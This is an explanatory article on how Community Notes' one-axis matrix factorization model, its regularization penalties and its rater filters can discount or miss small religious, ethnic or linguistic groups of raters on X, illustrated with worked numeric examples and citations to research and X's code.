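# Why Community Notes–style bridging models can miss small groups of raters

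## How Community Notes turns ratings into a published note

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking program of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it, and other contributors rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Most notes never appear in public. According to X's help page, a note appears under the post "if enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful".

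This approach, which researchers call bridging, ranks items by agreement among people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. It requires knowing who usually disagrees with whom, which Community Notes infers from the ratings alone, without asking contributors about their politics, religion or origin. Depending on its details, the model may therefore miss a religious, ethnic or linguistic group whose members rate few notes.

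Community Notes began in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, which published notes that won a large majority of ratings and did not yet use bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the old rule required at least 84% helpful ratings and was replaced on 28 February 2022. Contributors tend to approve notes from their own side, so under a majority rule the side with more raters can publish the notes it favors.

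*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Twitter staff, introduced the replacement algorithm. The paper compared candidate algorithms in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users who did not take part in the Birdwatch program. Notes selected by the new algorithm scored higher on perceived helpfulness than notes selected by the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and about ten among Republicans. Because the survey compared results by party, it is good evidence of bridging between the two American parties but provides little evidence about other divides.

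### The rating model

Imagine a table with one row for each rater and one column for each note. Most cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. Matrix factorization explains such a table with a few numbers for each rater and each note. The Community Notes model predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which refits this model to X's public data, codes a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The 2022 description has only the values 0 and 1. The four terms work as follows.

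- μ is one number for the whole system, and it reflects how readily raters in general choose "helpful".
- i_u is the rater's intercept. A lenient rater has a high one, a severe rater a low one.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the part of its rating that neither viewpoint nor the leniency of its raters explains. The main publication rule uses this number.
- f_u and f_n are factors. They place the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement, with zero as the neutral midpoint. When both lie on the same side their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. On opposite sides the product is negative and the prediction falls.

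The model receives no information about which end of the axis is left and which is right. Reversing the sign of every factor would leave every product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Andreou and Sirivianos interpreted the main axis as left against right after the model was fitted, because topics such as immigration and elections separate strongly along it.

Fitting the model means choosing all these numbers at once so as to make the following total as small as possible:

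Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The first sum includes only the ratings people gave. The other two parts are the penalty, which pulls intercepts and factors toward zero unless the ratings support larger values. Without it, a note with five ratings could get an extreme score by luck. Andreou and Sirivianos start the rater and note intercepts at zero and the factors at small random values, then adjust them all together 300 times, each time in the direction that lowers the total. In their version, each rating adds to the error term but not to the penalty on its rater or note, so the pull toward zero is strongest for raters and notes with few ratings.

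### Why the intercept penalty is larger

The penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). Wojcik and colleagues chose the higher intercept penalty because they were more worried about publishing a bad note than about missing a good one.

Suppose ten raters all sit at +1 on the axis and rate a note helpful, and that μ and the raters' intercepts together predict 0.3 for each of them. The remaining 0.7 of approval could mean that the note is good or that it suits that side. The ratings fit both explanations equally well because nobody from the other side has rated, so the penalty determines how the model divides the approval. The total of error and penalty is smallest when the factor takes five times as much of the approval as the intercept, which gives the note a factor of 0.58 and an intercept of only 0.12. With equal penalties, each would be 0.35.

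The split also depends on the raters' positions on the axis. If all the raters share a position *x*, the intercept receives close to 1/(1 + 5x²) of the unexplained approval. At *x* = 1 that is one sixth. At *x* = 0.1 it is about 95%, and the same ten helpful ratings would give the note an intercept of 0.66. The model therefore discounts one-sided approval only to the extent that it has already placed the raters on one side of the axis. If ten people agree for reasons that the axis does not capture, their ratings raise the intercept as much as those of ten neutral raters would.

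### The threshold, with two notes

Under the basic rule of 2022, X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and a note in between needs more ratings. 0.40 is also the default threshold in *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*, the part of X's public code that scores notes separately for certain modelling groups, which X defines by region, country or language. The deployed pipeline adds other conditions, including a filter on raters, a minimum number of net helpful ratings and a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note's factor.

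The table shows two invented notes with the same number of helpful ratings. As before, μ and the rater intercepts predict 0.3, and the raters' positions are fixed at −1 or +1. In a real fit, those positions would also move.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the camp at −1 | 10, of which 9 helpful | 2, none helpful |
| Ratings from the camp at +1 | 10, of which 9 helpful | 18, all helpful |
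| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 90% |
| Note factor | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Note intercept | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Result at the 0.40 threshold | published | not published |

The old 84% rule would have published both. For note B the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater at +1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a rater at −1, which matches the ratings almost exactly, and the viewpoint term does most of that work. (The formula printed in *Birdwatch* can also be read as charging the penalty once for every rating. The intercepts would then be 0.52 and 0.17, with the same results.)

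Note B also shows how strongly the rarer side can affect the result. If its two raters at −1 had chosen "helpful", the note's intercept would have been 0.69 instead of 0.20. These two ratings out of twenty decide the outcome because the model has placed the people who gave them opposite the other eighteen. A group gains this influence by having a different position on the axis from the majority, and that position has to come from its members' earlier ratings.

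Andreou and Sirivianos tested how closely the intercept tracks X's actual decisions by fitting a one-axis model to part of the data. Their estimated intercept is higher for a randomly chosen published note than for a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3% of the time, while the factor alone does no better than chance. The figure falls to 88% when the comparison includes the many notes still awaiting a verdict, which is unsurprising given the extra conditions in the pipeline.

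### Why there is only one axis

The equation also works if f_u and f_n are lists of numbers, one for each axis of disagreement. A model's rank is the number of axes it may fit, and X's deployed scorers each use a rank of one. Wojcik and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they used one axis to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a small dataset as though they were real patterns. When they tried a second axis, the error on ratings kept out of the fit fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and the results became harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add axes as the number of contributors grew.

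Using one factor to avoid overfitting made sense in 2022. After filtering out the least active raters and least rated notes, the dataset had 124,241 ratings, from 3,261 raters on 7,088 notes. The data have since grown more than a thousandfold, but X still uses one factor "to avoid overfitting" and still expects to add more as the data grow, according to its current documentation as quoted by Andreou and Sirivianos. When Andreou and Sirivianos refit the model themselves, they found evidence of a second axis.

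In a recommender system, such as one that suggests films, the rank is a technical setting that affects how good the suggestions are. In Community Notes, it determines how many kinds of disagreement can affect whether a note is published. With a single axis, the model counts two raters who share a position on it as one side, even if they differ deeply on something else.

### How full the table is

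Andreou and Sirivianos used the snapshot of 14 June 2026. They kept notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, repeating the filter until it removed no more notes or raters, and set aside 2% of the ratings for testing. That left 212.9 million ratings, 2.33 million notes and 1.07 million raters.

This comes to about 199 ratings per rater and 91 per note. But the table has some 2.5 trillion cells, and the ratings fill only about 0.0085% of them. The 2022 table was far smaller but denser, with about 0.54% of its cells full. More data have therefore not connected raters more closely through the notes they rate. The model needs these connections because it learns that two people disagree from their ratings of the same notes, or of notes linked by a chain of other raters.

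The typical note or rater has fewer ratings than the average. Half of all notes have 37 ratings or fewer, and a third have fewer than 20. The most active 10% of raters cast 61.5% of all ratings, and the top 1% cast 23.1%. Raters in the top 10% have therefore given roughly 1,230 ratings each on average, compared with about 85 for everyone else.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. That is true of a single note, where each rater has one rating. But the model fits the ideology axis to the whole table of ratings, so the most active raters have the most influence on what the axis measures. A person with 1,230 ratings contributes about fourteen times as many squared errors to that fit as a person with 85.

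Which cells are empty also depends partly on which accounts people follow. In the Birdwatch pilot, people mostly rated notes on posts they came across in ordinary use of Twitter, so an author's followers were much more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. A community that follows different accounts from everyone else will tend to rate different notes, so few notes will have ratings from both that community and the people the model would need to distinguish it from.

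### What counts as a small group

For this model, a small group is a set of raters who share a viewpoint and supply a small share of all ratings. The number of raters in a group can be a poor guide to that share. Ten thousand raters would be nearly 1% of the raters in the 2026 data, but if each had given 20 ratings, they would supply under 0.1% of the ratings. One thousand raters with the average activity of the top tenth would supply six times as many. A large religious community is therefore a small group if few of its members rate, while a much smaller community of very active raters may not be one.

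Small groups of raters are not easy to find in the public files. These contain note texts, ratings and each note's status history under pseudonymous identifiers, so an outsider cannot read a rater's religion or ethnicity from them. An outsider can, however, work out how a group would fare in the model. There are three situations to distinguish, which can be illustrated with an imaginary religious minority and a note that misdescribes one of its rituals.

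A small group's objection to a note may be missing from the ratings table used to fit the model. Either none of its members rates the note, or the few who do have given fewer than ten ratings in all, so the minimum-activity filter removes them before the first fit.

A small group may be present in the data but have too few ratings in common. Each member may have rated only a dozen or so notes, most of which few others in the group have rated. The model is fitted to these ratings, but the regularization penalty keeps the members' factors near zero, and the ratings overlap too little for a common pattern to emerge.

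A small group may also be outvoted, even if its members rate often enough to give the model ample data on each of them. For example, 15 members might rate a note "not helpful" while 300 other raters, half from each political camp, rate it "helpful". If the 15 are neutral on the political axis and the baseline is again 0.3, their ratings lower the note's intercept from 0.70 to 0.65, and X's basic rule still publishes the note.

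Giving the 15 dissenting ratings more weight could change the outcome for the outvoted group, but reweighting would not help the absent group because it submitted no ratings.

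## Where a small group's ratings go when the model has one axis

If a small group's view cuts across the main divide, a one-axis model has no term for it. Fitting the model to the group's ratings can still change the members' own factors and the intercepts of the notes they rate. Any remaining gap between an actual rating and the predicted one is the residual.

The axis is whichever single pattern best explains the ratings, which may not be the most important division in a society. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, includes an expert's example. A country may have a prominent liberal–conservative divide, but if its contributors rated notes by whether the post supports a particular soccer star, the model would learn the soccer divide instead. A small group has little effect on which pattern the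 model learns because it supplies few of the ratings.

### The rater's factor

In this example, four notes about the customs of a religious minority have factors of +1, +1, −1 and −1 on the political axis. Only notes 1 and 3 are accurate, so each political side has one accurate and one inaccurate note. In the table, a plus is a rating one unit above what a neutral rater would give, and a minus is one unit below.

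| Rater | Note 1 (+1) | Note 2 (+1) | Note 3 (−1) | Note 4 (−1) | Factor | Rater intercept | Left in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | + | + | − | − | 1 | 0 | nothing |
| Minority member | + | − | + | − | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Minority member who leans to one side | + | + | + | − | 0.5 | 0.5 | half |

If we hold the notes' positions fixed and ignore the penalty, the best factor for a rater is found by multiplying each rating by the note's position and averaging the results. For the minority member this is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0. For the member who leans to one side it is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

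The minority member rated with complete consistency but looks like a centrist. The member who leans to one side looks like a mild partisan who is also rather lenient. The model predicts that she will rate notes 3 and 4 neutrally, although she approved of one and rejected the other.

These positions affect how much the members' later ratings raise a note's intercept. Suppose the ten raters in the earlier example, who are the only people to rate a note and all rate it "helpful", belong to the minority. If the model has placed them at 0, the note gets an intercept of 0.69, which is high enough for publication under the basic rule. The same ratings produce an intercept of only 0.31, which is too low, if the model has placed them at 0.5. In both cases, the model doesn't represent what the ten raters have in common.

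Some evidence from X suggests that a single axis picks up a little of a second divide. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same ratings with one axis and with two, and they interpret the second axis as trust in institutions. They then regressed each note's distance from zero in the one-axis fit on its distances from zero in the two-axis fit. The one-axis distance rose by 0.79 per unit on the political axis and by 0.19 per unit on the second. On its own, the second axis accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in the one-axis distance. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared X's own factor with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it aligns with left and right and, in part, with hostility to elites. This is the pattern we would expect if a single axis picked up part of a second divide.

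### The note's intercept

For raters near the middle of the axis, a note's intercept follows the average of their ratings. Goyal and colleagues observe that all raters count equally once ideology is accounted for, so a small group's effect is its share of the note's ratings multiplied by the gap between its average rating and everyone else's.

Suppose 96% of a note's raters average 0.9, and the other 4%, all from the religious minority, average 0.1. The minority's ratings lower the note's mean by 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032, from 0.9 to 0.868. With a baseline of 0.3, its intercept falls from 0.60 to about 0.57, still above the 0.40 needed for publication. The note stays published until the objectors supply 25% of its ratings. If the other raters averaged only 0.75, the intercept without the objectors would be 0.45. That is 0.05 above the threshold, and the gap between the two groups' averages would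 be 0.65, so the note would stay published until the objectors supplied 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%, of its ratings.

This calculation ignores the penalty. It also assumes that the objectors are neutral on the political axis, that the other raters come evenly from both sides, and that members of the group are no harsher overall than other raters. If members object to many notes, the fit lowers their rater intercepts. Those lower intercepts account for part of their objection to the next note, so the objection lowers that note's intercept less.

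The relevant share is the group's share of the ratings on the note being scored. A group that supplies 0.1% of all ratings could supply 8% of those on a note about itself if its members look for the note, but its share might stay well below 1% if the note is on a widely seen post.

Raters whom the model has placed at the rarer end of the main axis have far more influence. In the earlier example of note B, two such raters out of twenty lowered the intercept from 0.69 to 0.20. In a pool of twenty neutral raters, the same two objections would have lowered it by only about 0.10. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data, for notes that X displayed and later withdrew. The paper describes rerunning the selection algorithm with only the ratings of people it classes as general raters, leaving out those with a marked viewpoint. The scores of the withdrawn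 notes rose substantially, while those of stable notes fell slightly. The paper concludes that negative ratings from a small group of "dissimilar" raters contributed directly to the withdrawals. A small group can therefore bring down a note if its members disagree along the axis the model has learned.

The refit by Andreou and Sirivianos also shows what happens to intercepts when the dissent runs along a different axis. They took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on politics and sorted them by how far each note lay from zero on the second axis. From the least to the most divided group, the average intercept in the one-axis fit fell from 0.793 to 0.581. (These values come from their own fit and are not comparable with X's threshold of 0.40.)

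The two-axis fit showed nearly the same fall, from 0.801 to 0.563, so the missing axis doesn't seem to explain it. Some of these notes may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis fit loses the information that raters at one end of the second axis support them, and represents each only as a weakly political note with lower appeal. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that a two-axis fit would not get these notes published under the present rule either, because the rule depends on the intercept. An extra axis helps a group only if the publication rule also uses it.

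The second axis in this test divides a large share of all raters, which makes it easier to detect. The ratings of a small religious or linguistic group would have less effect on both the factors and the intercepts.

### The unexplained residual

In the four-note table, the minority member's whole rating pattern ends up in the residual. The same is true, on average, for someone who rates by tossing a coin. Both have an expected factor of zero, and their ratings differ from the model's predictions by the same amount. The model cannot distinguish a consistent view that lies off the axis from carelessness using one person's ratings alone.

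Comparing two people's ratings of the same notes is the only way to distinguish a group member from the coin-tosser. If two members both rate four notes +, −, +, −, the product of their residuals is +1 on each note, for a total of 4. If the coin-tosser replaces one of them, the expected total is 0. A second axis would capture the shared pattern if enough members had rated enough of the same notes. A one-axis model doesn't compare residuals across raters, and the basic publication rule doesn't use them.

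*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) makes a related argument about how platforms judge contributors. It proposes inferring a person's reliability from the structure of their errors instead of their agreement with the majority, and using the resulting scores as weights when combining ratings. In principle, this could separate a steady dissenter from an erratic rater. The paper also warns that rewarding people for matching the eventual consensus encourages them to conform. When a member of a small group conforms, they leave no distinctive pattern in the table for any model to recover.

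### Two ways a group can lose

The outcome depends on whether the group opposes a note or needs it. When raters on the left and right both accept a note that the group finds demeaning, the group's objections change little because it supplies only 4% of the ratings.

The Oversight Board describes a worse version, in which the two sides agree because they share a prejudice against the minority, so the prejudice serves as the "bridge". A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence of such majoritarian effects on X in India, where political divisions involve religion, language, ethnicity and caste at once. The Board considers the risk plausible enough to assess before a notes program launches in a new country, but says this limited example makes it hard to know how general the problem is.

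Now suppose a post spreads a false claim about one of the minority's rituals and a note corrects it. Members of the minority all rate the note "helpful". Other raters don't object to it but see little need for it, and their ratings average "somewhat helpful", or 0.5. With a baseline of 0.3, their ratings alone would give the note an intercept of 0.20. If members supply 4% of the ratings, the intercept rises to 0.22. Members would have to supply 40% for the note to reach the threshold, so the other raters' indifference is enough to keep the correction from appearing.

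But if hardly anyone outside the group rates the correction, ten members whom the model has placed at 0 could publish it by themselves under the basic rule, as in the earlier example. The correction might therefore appear when few people have seen the post and disappear as more people rate the correction.

A missing correction may mislead readers, not only leave them uninformed. A 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite this study and infer that uneven coverage can make unlabeled posts in a neglected community look as if someone had checked them.

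The model treats a small group's ratings the same way whether the group is right or wrong. The group's members might reject an accurate note because it embarrasses them, or support a misleading one because it flatters them. Bridging is partly meant to stop a single group from publishing misleading notes, and it is impossible to tell from ratings alone who is right. Losing the group's viewpoint is still a defect, because it hides the disagreement from anyone who might want to examine it.

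### What recommender systems add

Community Notes borrowed its model from recommender systems, where researchers have studied minorities more directly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyzes a system that estimates everyone's ratings and recommends one item to each user. It starts with a "majority–minority matrix", which divides both users and items into a majority set and a minority set. Neither group of users has any interest in the other group's items, so the matrix has zeros for those ratings.

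The system keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings table. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, which grows with the number of users and items involved and with the size of the ratings. The theorem assumes that the minority's strongest pattern is weaker than the majority's weakest one, and that the system's cut-off lies between them. Under these assumptions, the system learns all of the majority's patterns and none of the minority's, so it recommends a favorite item to every majority user and a popular item that doesn't interest her to every minority user.

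In an invented example, 60 users each give a rating of 1 to the same 20 popular items, 40 other users do the same for another 20, and 5 minority users do so for 4 niche items. Each group's ratings form a pattern with a singular value of √(users × items), so the three patterns have strengths of about 35, 28 and 4.5. A cut-off of 10 removes the minority's pattern completely, even though its five members agree perfectly and the table has no missing ratings.

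Missing ratings can also produce the same result. Fedorova and colleagues consider a system that fills the gaps with the simplest table consistent with the observed ratings. If those ratings include no positive rating of a minority item by a minority user, the sparsest such table has zeros for all minority items. In their examples, this can happen when just two of 100 cells are unobserved.

Community Notes also limits the number of patterns, and more strictly than the system in the theorem, which adds patterns as long as they are strong enough. X's scorers use only one axis, however strong the next pattern is.

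The zeros apply less well to Community Notes, where an unrated note is a blank that has no effect on the fit, and a zero means that someone rated the note "not helpful". The groups are also unlikely to be so separate, since members of a religious minority presumably rate notes about crypto scams much as other people do. But Fedorova and colleagues report similar results for groups whose tastes overlap.

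The harm also takes a different form. Community Notes gives every reader the same verdict rather than a personal selection, so a bad estimate of one member's taste does not give that person worse notes. Instead, the group loses some influence over the shared verdict. It keeps the rest because the Community Notes model has intercepts, which the recommender in the theorem lacks. Even when the model discards the group's pattern, each member's rating still counts toward the note's intercept, as in the 4% example.

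Earlier experiments found nearly the opposite error. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics, one of them unlike the rest. A fifth of the users formed the minority. Each minority user liked the unusual topic and one mainstream topic equally, while majority users liked two mainstream topics. The researchers trained a standard matrix factorization model on 10% of the possible ratings and looked at the two items it ranked highest for each user.

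Over 99% of the items recommended to minority users came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% under their true preferences. No minority user received one item from each topic, although 30% of the ideal pairs would have been mixed. Guo and colleagues also constructed, for each pair of items, an artificial user who liked those two and nothing else. The model recommended only about 35% of the mixed pairs even to the users constructed to like them.

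The minority in this experiment was large, at 20%, and the model did detect it. But the model wrongly treated liking minority items as evidence against liking mainstream ones, because most other users who liked the mainstream items did not like the minority's. A single position per user cannot be close to two sets of items that are far apart. The same pattern appeared in real film ratings from MovieLens. Of all the possible pairs among 400 popular films, the model recommended only 8.1% together to any user.

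Community Notes doesn't recommend lists of two items, but it also gives each person a single position. If members of a religious minority side with the left on notes about discrimination and with the right on notes about religious schools, their factor averages the two and may describe them badly on both subjects. Adding dimensions may not fix this. When Guo and colleagues raised the number to 128 in a companion simulation, predictions improved but the range of pairs users received did not.

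### When one axis is enough

A group whose view coincides with a main camp does not have this problem. If its members rate the four notes +, +, −, −, they get a factor of 1 and leave no residual, like the partisan in the table. The model can fit their ratings without data showing that they belong to a religious minority. When their side has fewer raters on a note, they can have as much influence as the two dissenters on note B. Some small groups may agree with a main camp on many subjects, particularly where parties divide along religious or ethnic lines.

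A good overall fit is weak evidence that the model captures a particular group's views. Suppose a member of the group has rated 40 notes, half with a factor of +1 and half with a factor of −1, and agrees with one camp on 38 of them. If the two exceptions fall on opposite sides, the member's factor is (38 − 2) / 40 = 0.9. The model then correctly predicts the direction of 95% of the member's ratings, but the two it gets wrong may be on the only notes about the member's religion.

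The same difficulty arises in analyzing parliamentary votes. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, showed that when parties are strongly polarized, a single dimension fits the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues. If most notes are partisan, one axis could likewise look sufficient, because raters would have few chances to show their other disagreements.

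Some experts who advised the Oversight Board defended the simple design on different grounds. They argued that the algorithm is meant to find limited areas of agreement, not to represent every political division, so its notes can still be useful in a society with several such divisions. This is a fair defense of notes on subjects where the missing divisions do not matter, such as a faked photograph of a storm. It is much weaker for a note about a minority, where the missing division may be the one readers would want the note to bridge.

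Adding axes also carries a statistical risk. *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail* (Sharma and Karypis, 2019) tested matrix factorization on ratings from four film and music services. Prediction errors were larger for users and items with few ratings than for those with many. On MovieLens, adding dimensions reduced the error for frequently rated items but increased it for rarely rated items and for users who rated little. A model with a second axis may therefore misplace members of a small group who rate only occasionally, even if that axis describes a real disagreement.

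## How penalties and rater filters discount unusual raters

If members of a small group rate only occasionally, the penalty pulls their positions toward the middle, even when the main axis describes their views fairly well. The penalty leaves their ratings in the table, but X's filters remove them.

### How many ratings a position takes

If we hold the notes' factors fixed, the penalized fit gives each rater the factor

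f_u = Σ f_n e / (Σ f_n² + penalty)

Both sums run over the notes the person has rated, and e is the remainder of each rating after subtracting μ and the two intercepts. Without the penalty, the formula gives the position that best fits the person's ratings. The penalty multiplies that position by the fraction Σ f_n² / (Σ f_n² + penalty), which grows as the person rates more notes and as those notes lie farther from the middle of the axis.

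The size of the penalty depends on whether the squared errors and squared factors are summed or averaged. Andreou and Sirivianos sum them, as does the objective printed in *Auditing the Auditors*, so the penalty in the formula is 0.03 however much data there is. But a program can instead average the errors over all ratings and the squared factors over all raters. Multiplying this version by the number of ratings makes it comparable to the summed one, and the penalty becomes 0.03 times the number of ratings per rater. With 199 ratings per rater, as in the 2026 data, that is about 6.

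The table shows what a rater keeps under each convention if the notes have an average squared factor of 0.15. It includes rows for 85 ratings, the average given earlier for the less active 90% of raters, and 1,230 ratings, the average for the most active 10%.

| Ratings given | Σ f_n² | Position kept if summed | Position kept if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 98% | 20% |
| 85 | 12.8 | 99.8% | 68% |
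| 200 | 30 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 1,230 | 184.5 | over 99.9% | 97% |

X's code suggests that the program averages errors and penalties instead of summing them. The main scoring file, *mf base scorer*, halts a production run if the training error exceeds 0.16 after the first fit or 0.09 after the final one. These limits must apply to an average, because squared errors on 200 million ratings would add up to millions. The penalties are probably averaged too, unless the program minimizes a sum and only reports an average. If it averaged the errors but summed the penalties, the effective penalty would be about 6.4 million and every factor would collapse to zero. Goyal and colleagues give a summed objective for their own model, but during training they multiply one of its penalties by the number of ratings per rater, as averaging would require.

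Averaging would also lower the note intercepts in the earlier examples, which used the summed version. With 91 ratings per note, the penalty on a note's intercept would rise from 0.15 to 13.7. If the baseline stayed at 0.3, note A would score 0.36 instead of 0.60, and note B 0.12 instead of 0.20. Note A would still score about three times as high as note B, but it would need about 28 ratings in the same proportions instead of 20 to reach the threshold of 0.40.

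A rater's approval counts for more when their position is near zero, as in the earlier examples, and Goyal and colleagues point out that this applies to new raters generally. Suppose ten new raters belong at +1 but the penalty holds them at 0.2. If only they have rated a note, its intercept receives 83% of their explained approval, instead of the 17% it would receive if they were at +1.

The number of ratings is a poor guide to how well the model knows a member of a small group. Suppose she mostly rates notes about her community that do not divide the political camps, with factors of around 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to Σ f_n², so 200 such ratings add up to 2 and she keeps 25% of her position under averaging. They tell the model about as much as 13 ratings of ordinary notes. (The penalty weakens a possible second axis in a similar way, which raises the size a group needs to get one.)

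### Minimum ratings and the first round

Before the first fit, X removes notes with fewer than five raters and raters with fewer than ten ratings. According to X's documentation page *Contributor helpfulness scores*, Community Notes needs ten ratings to judge how similar a new rater's ratings are to other people's. Only ratings of notes that have at least five ratings count toward the ten. A speaker of a small language might rate 30 notes but fall short of the ten because only six of those notes ever attract five raters.

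The first fit then runs in two steps. X first fits a single modelling group, number 13, using only notes that received at least 75% of their ratings from that group, and then fits the whole table starting from those results. According to a comment in *mf base scorer*, without this starting point, the positions of sets of raters who share few notes with everyone else could flip to the opposite side of the axis from one run to the next.

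The comment shows how weakly the ratings tie some communities to the main axis. If a group shares few notes with other raters, reversing the signs of the group's positions and its notes' positions hardly changes the error. The starting point makes the result repeatable but adds no evidence about which camp the group resembles.

### The agreement filter

After the first round, X checks how often each rater's judgments matched the eventual verdicts. Community Notes documentation defines a rater's helpfulness score as

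(s − 10h) / t

t is the number of valid ratings the person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of notes the person rated "helpful" that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the note ended up as Helpful or Not Helpful and the person rated it within 48 hours of its creation and generally before its first verdict. These conditions stop people from raising their scores by rating old notes whose outcomes they already know.

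The second round, which produces the scores used for publication, includes only raters with a score of at least 0.66 and at least one valid rating. The default minimum score in *mf base scorer* is also 0.66.

The filter's effect on a small group depends on what share of its members' ratings are on notes about the group. Suppose a member matches the verdict on 85% of ordinary notes but opposes it on every note about her religion. If those notes make up 20% of her valid ratings, her score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and she stays. At 25% her score is 0.64, and X drops all her ratings, including those on unrelated subjects. The filter therefore tends to remove the members who focus most on notes about the group.

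Those removals make it harder for the group to stop a note. In the earlier example, a note with an intercept of 0.45 fell to the threshold when the group's objections made up about 8% of the ratings. If the filter removes half of the objectors, the group's objections have to make up about 14% of the ratings before filtering to have the same effect.

Ratings on a note that never gets a verdict are not valid, so they bring a rater neither a penalty for disagreement nor any credit. In a community whose notes rarely get enough ratings for a verdict, even an active rater may have no valid ratings, and X then leaves that person out of the second round.

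X also filters raters by the notes they have written. It takes the share of a contributor's notes that reached Helpful and subtracts five times the share that reached Not Helpful. If the result is below zero, the contributor's ratings do not count in the second round. The average intercept of their notes must also be at least 0.05. A contributor with one rejected note and five still awaiting a verdict gets −5/6 and is excluded. This happens whether the rejected note was poor or was an accurate correction that the other raters disliked.

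X skips the filter in models it fits to notes on particular topics because, according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), the filter "tends to remove too many ratings for the model to make confident predictions". The published code for modelling groups leaves the filter on by default, although some of those groups may also have little data.

Removing raters who disagree with the outcome would make the remaining ratings easier to predict even if the removed raters had all been right. The lower error ceiling in the final round, 0.09 instead of 0.16, is therefore not evidence that they were careless.

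### Why X filters at all

According to the Community Notes documentation, the filter is meant to give more influence to people who can tell which notes people with different viewpoints will find helpful, and to make manipulation harder. The concern about manipulation is well founded. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and became Helpful about three hours after the post. Shadow of Ezra, the account that made the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". The note lost its Helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another.

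The timing does not prove that the subscribers brought the note down, since other raters may also have turned against it. But a campaign like this is hard to distinguish from a small community that has just discovered a note about itself. In both cases, many people with short rating histories arrive at one note and rate it the same way. Requiring raters to have at least ten ratings and a record of agreement will exclude many of the subscribers and, for the same reasons, many of the community's members.

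Experienced raters can also coordinate. Goyal and colleagues simulated this on real data from May to October 2024 by forming 100 groups of raters, each with at least 50 past ratings and a clear political position. Each group gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. Larger groups moved the targeted notes' scores further. A filter based on past agreement might not stop such raters, because they can rate all other notes normally.

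### Gates on the note

The 0.5 limit on a note's factor stops notes with very one-sided support, but only if raters divide along the main axis. A note that offends only one religious minority can have a factor near zero and pass easily.

The main rule for rejecting notes also misses small groups. By default, X marks a note Not Helpful if its intercept falls below a threshold, and *mf base scorer* lowers that threshold for notes with larger factors. This gives a note supported by one political camp some protection against rejection by the other. A note supported by a small group whose members have factors near zero does not get this protection, because the model does not represent its supporters as a side.

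In February 2025, X added a second way to reject a note, which uses only the sign of each rater's factor. According to the Community Notes documentation, a note becomes Not Helpful if it has at least three raters on each side of zero, its helpfulness ratio is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the two ratios average 0.3 or less. Suppose 20 people rate a correction about a minority's ritual, and the four who belong to the minority approve it while the other 16 reject it. If the members' factors are near zero and fall two on each side, with ten raters on each side in all, both ratios are 0.2 and X rejects the note. The members all support the note, but the rule counts them as a small minority in each political camp. The rejection can also count against the member who wrote the note, under the authorship condition above.

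Two settings in *mf_group_scorer.py*, the code for modelling groups, require a minimum number and ratio of net helpful ratings from a "minority", with defaults of 4 and 0.05. The file does not define the word, but the scorer works from ratings, note histories and enrollment records, so it most plausibly means the side of the main axis with fewer raters on the note, rather than a religious or ethnic minority. If so, the settings guard against one political camp publishing a note alone but do not help a group that the axis does not separate.

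Another check could give a small group some influence. Raters who reject a note can mark it "incorrect", and X estimates how likely each rater was to do so from properties including the rater's and the note's factors. If the mark is "surprisingly popular" among people who were unlikely to use it, Community Notes holds the note to a higher threshold or blocks it. Members of a minority who seldom call notes incorrect might trigger this check when a note misdescribes their ritual. The check would then use information from their objections that the intercept doesn't capture, though a few marks among hundreds of ratings may still not be enough.

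### When raters anticipate the verdict

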